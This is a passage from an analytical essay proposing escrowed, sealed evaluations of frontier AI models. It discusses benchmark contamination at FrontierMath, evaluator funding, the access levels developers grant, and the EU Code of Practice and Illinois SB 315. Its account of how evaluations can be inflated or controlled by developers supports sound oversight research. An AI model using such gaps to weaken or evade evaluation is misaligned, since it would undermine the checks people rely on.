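A gap usually has to be about twice the standard error, here 15 points, before chance is unlikely to explain it. The holdout could therefore expose gross cheating but would probably miss a score inflated by 5 points. GPT-5.4 runs on OpenAI's servers, so even the 20 fully held-out problems had to pass through those servers during the test.

None of this shows that OpenAI broke its promise. The damage was to Epoch's reputation, and earlier disclosure would have prevented most of it. Epoch now promises to disclose who sponsors its benchmarks and who can see the data. In June 2026 it released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

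Epoch AI has chosen different terms for a newer collection of unsolved problems, described in its *FrontierMath*. It charges for access to the programs that check solutions, but offers everyone the same terms and gives nobody exclusive rights. An escrow could copy this rule. It should also refuse to hold a test set that the developer under test owns, since that developer could demand a copy.

### Who should pay?

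Epoch took OpenAI's money because good tests are expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million. An escrow would also have to pay for secure machines, lawyers, and engineers who can review code. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, warns in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside testing can't grow to the necessary size without a clear economic model.

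AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. MINT Research reports that it accepts API credits, which pay for use of a model, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Credits are harder to misuse than cash because they can't pay anybody's salary. But they save AVERI money, and a developer could stop giving them after a bad report. They would also be little help in a sealed test, because it runs the model on a rented machine instead of through the API.

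Other nonprofits think developers should pay. FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges companies for its services to avoid subsidising them. Epoch AI has a similar policy and aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. However, its largest source of money is a donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. An organisation with that kind of support can afford to lose a developer's business.

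OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or credits, and some decline. It promises that payment never depends on the results. This rules out the most direct pressure, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before founding AVERI, has suggested weakening that incentive by having the industry pay into a common pool, or by adopting a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He is most confident that auditors need an explicit policy, because without one they may drift towards taking auditees' money and accepting weak standards. He cites financial auditing as a warning, because companies there generally choose and pay their own auditors.

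The two ideas fit together well in an escrow. Each developer could pay a yearly fee based on its revenue, and a board independent of the developers could assign the evaluator and the host for each test. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 is a partial precedent. It made US listed companies fund the body that oversees their auditors, but the companies still choose the auditors, so Brundage's second idea goes further than the Act.

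### What developers accept already

Developers do let outsiders test their models. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI describes giving assessors access to early versions of its models, to versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, to the model's private reasoning. It provides zero data retention "where needed". When OpenAI ran experiments that retrained a model to find its worst-case abilities, it asked outsiders to review its methods instead of running their own tests. It argued that few organisations outside the major developers had the necessary infrastructure.

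OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews whatever they publish for confidentiality and accuracy before approving it. Its sample contract terms treat an unreleased model's answers as OpenAI's confidential information, along with any work product an assessor creates or discovers by using the model. An evaluator who found a new way around the safeguards would therefore need OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI would lose that control if an escrow released the agreed score automatically, which could be a bigger obstacle to its agreement than the security of the weights.

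The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar position. It wants assessors to prove that they can handle secrets before they receive any, and then to receive only the information they need, with weights and training data protected. It proposes no matching duty for developers to protect the assessors' secrets.

API access suits these preferences because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer can also limit the number of requests and end access at any time. Hurel and colleagues rated the risks of each kind of access after three workshops with evaluators, developers and security specialists. They rated model theft a medium risk from someone who can only send prompts, since many answers can help train an imitation, and a high risk from someone who can read the weights. These ratings are expert judgements from a project that Google supported.

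Hurel and colleagues list enclaves and data destruction clauses among the defences against theft, which is encouraging for an escrow. But they make the developer responsible for the enclave, as in the Gemini pilot. Their seven categories of risk include theft, manipulation and forgotten login accounts, but not a developer reading the evaluator's questions. This omission supports Bucknall and colleagues' complaint that current practice neglects the evaluator's side.

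Developers also want to keep to their release dates, and the employees who could set up a secure test are usually busy with the release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An escrow would have to agree its contracts and review the shared code months ahead, so that only the final weights had to arrive in the last week before release.

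Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels, based on both what evaluators can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it. The table's last column adds how well each level would suit an escrow.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Fit with an escrow evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers, with minimal information | Good for fixed questions |
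| AL2, "grey-box" | Some internal data, such as the probability of each token, and the ability to train the model further | Possible, but the parties must limit the output, because token probabilities can reveal the model's design |
| AL3, "white-box" | Full access to internal activity and comprehensive information | Hard to set up, but potentially the most useful |

An escrow is most useful at AL3. Developers rarely grant AL3 access because an evaluator could use it to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such access may become suitable if privacy-preserving tools can support it. Inside an enclave, an evaluator could run an approved program on the model's internal activity and leave with only the conclusions.

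A developer can also give outside evaluators deep access without moving the weights by letting them work on its premises. METR's investigators worked this way at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. MINT Research reports that the agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training and how OpenAI could address it. Evaluators can learn a lot on site, but the developer controls the building and machines and can refuse to discuss a subject.

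### What the law requires

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Signatories agree to give independent outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Hurel and colleagues note that this access includes, where appropriate, the model's internals and versions without safeguards.

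According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times what the Claude evaluators had. But a signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

Under the Code's measure on monitoring models after release, signatories agree not to train on the inputs or outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission. This helps protect against contamination, but an evaluator can't check it any more easily than a promise of zero data retention. The Code also doesn't require developers to avoid seeing an evaluator's questions.

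Illinois has gone further by making outside audits compulsory. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and AVERI supported, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028 and publish a summary. Because the developer commissions the audit, it presumably also chooses the auditor, which Brundage's rule would forbid.

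SB 315 requires a compliance audit, which may depend more on documents and interviews than on test questions. It doesn't appear to require secrecy for an evaluator's tests either. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens of AVERI argues that rules like these require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. A developer could probably satisfy both the Code and SB 315 without using an escrow.

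### Why a developer might still agree

Customers and insurers may ask for more than the law requires. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brundage expects pressure from business buyers and insurers, and that a company insuring AI risks has donated to AVERI. An insurer wants an accurate score because it pays if the score is wrong. It might offer a lower premium for a test the developer couldn't have prepared for. This is still a prediction, and the donation is weak evidence that insurers will set such terms.

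A sealed test could also settle disputes over data retention like the one between ARC Prize and Anthropic. In an escrow evaluation that releases only a score, the evaluator never receives the model's answers and has almost nothing to misuse, so the developer would have much less reason to monitor the traffic, even with the safeguards off.

For most tests, an API with zero data retention is cheaper than escrow, and developers already know how to provide one. Developers are more likely to accept escrow when they badly want the result and the evaluator refuses to show its questions on any other terms. A government institute with classified questions about weapons is in the best position to insist on escrow, especially if its government is also the developer's customer.
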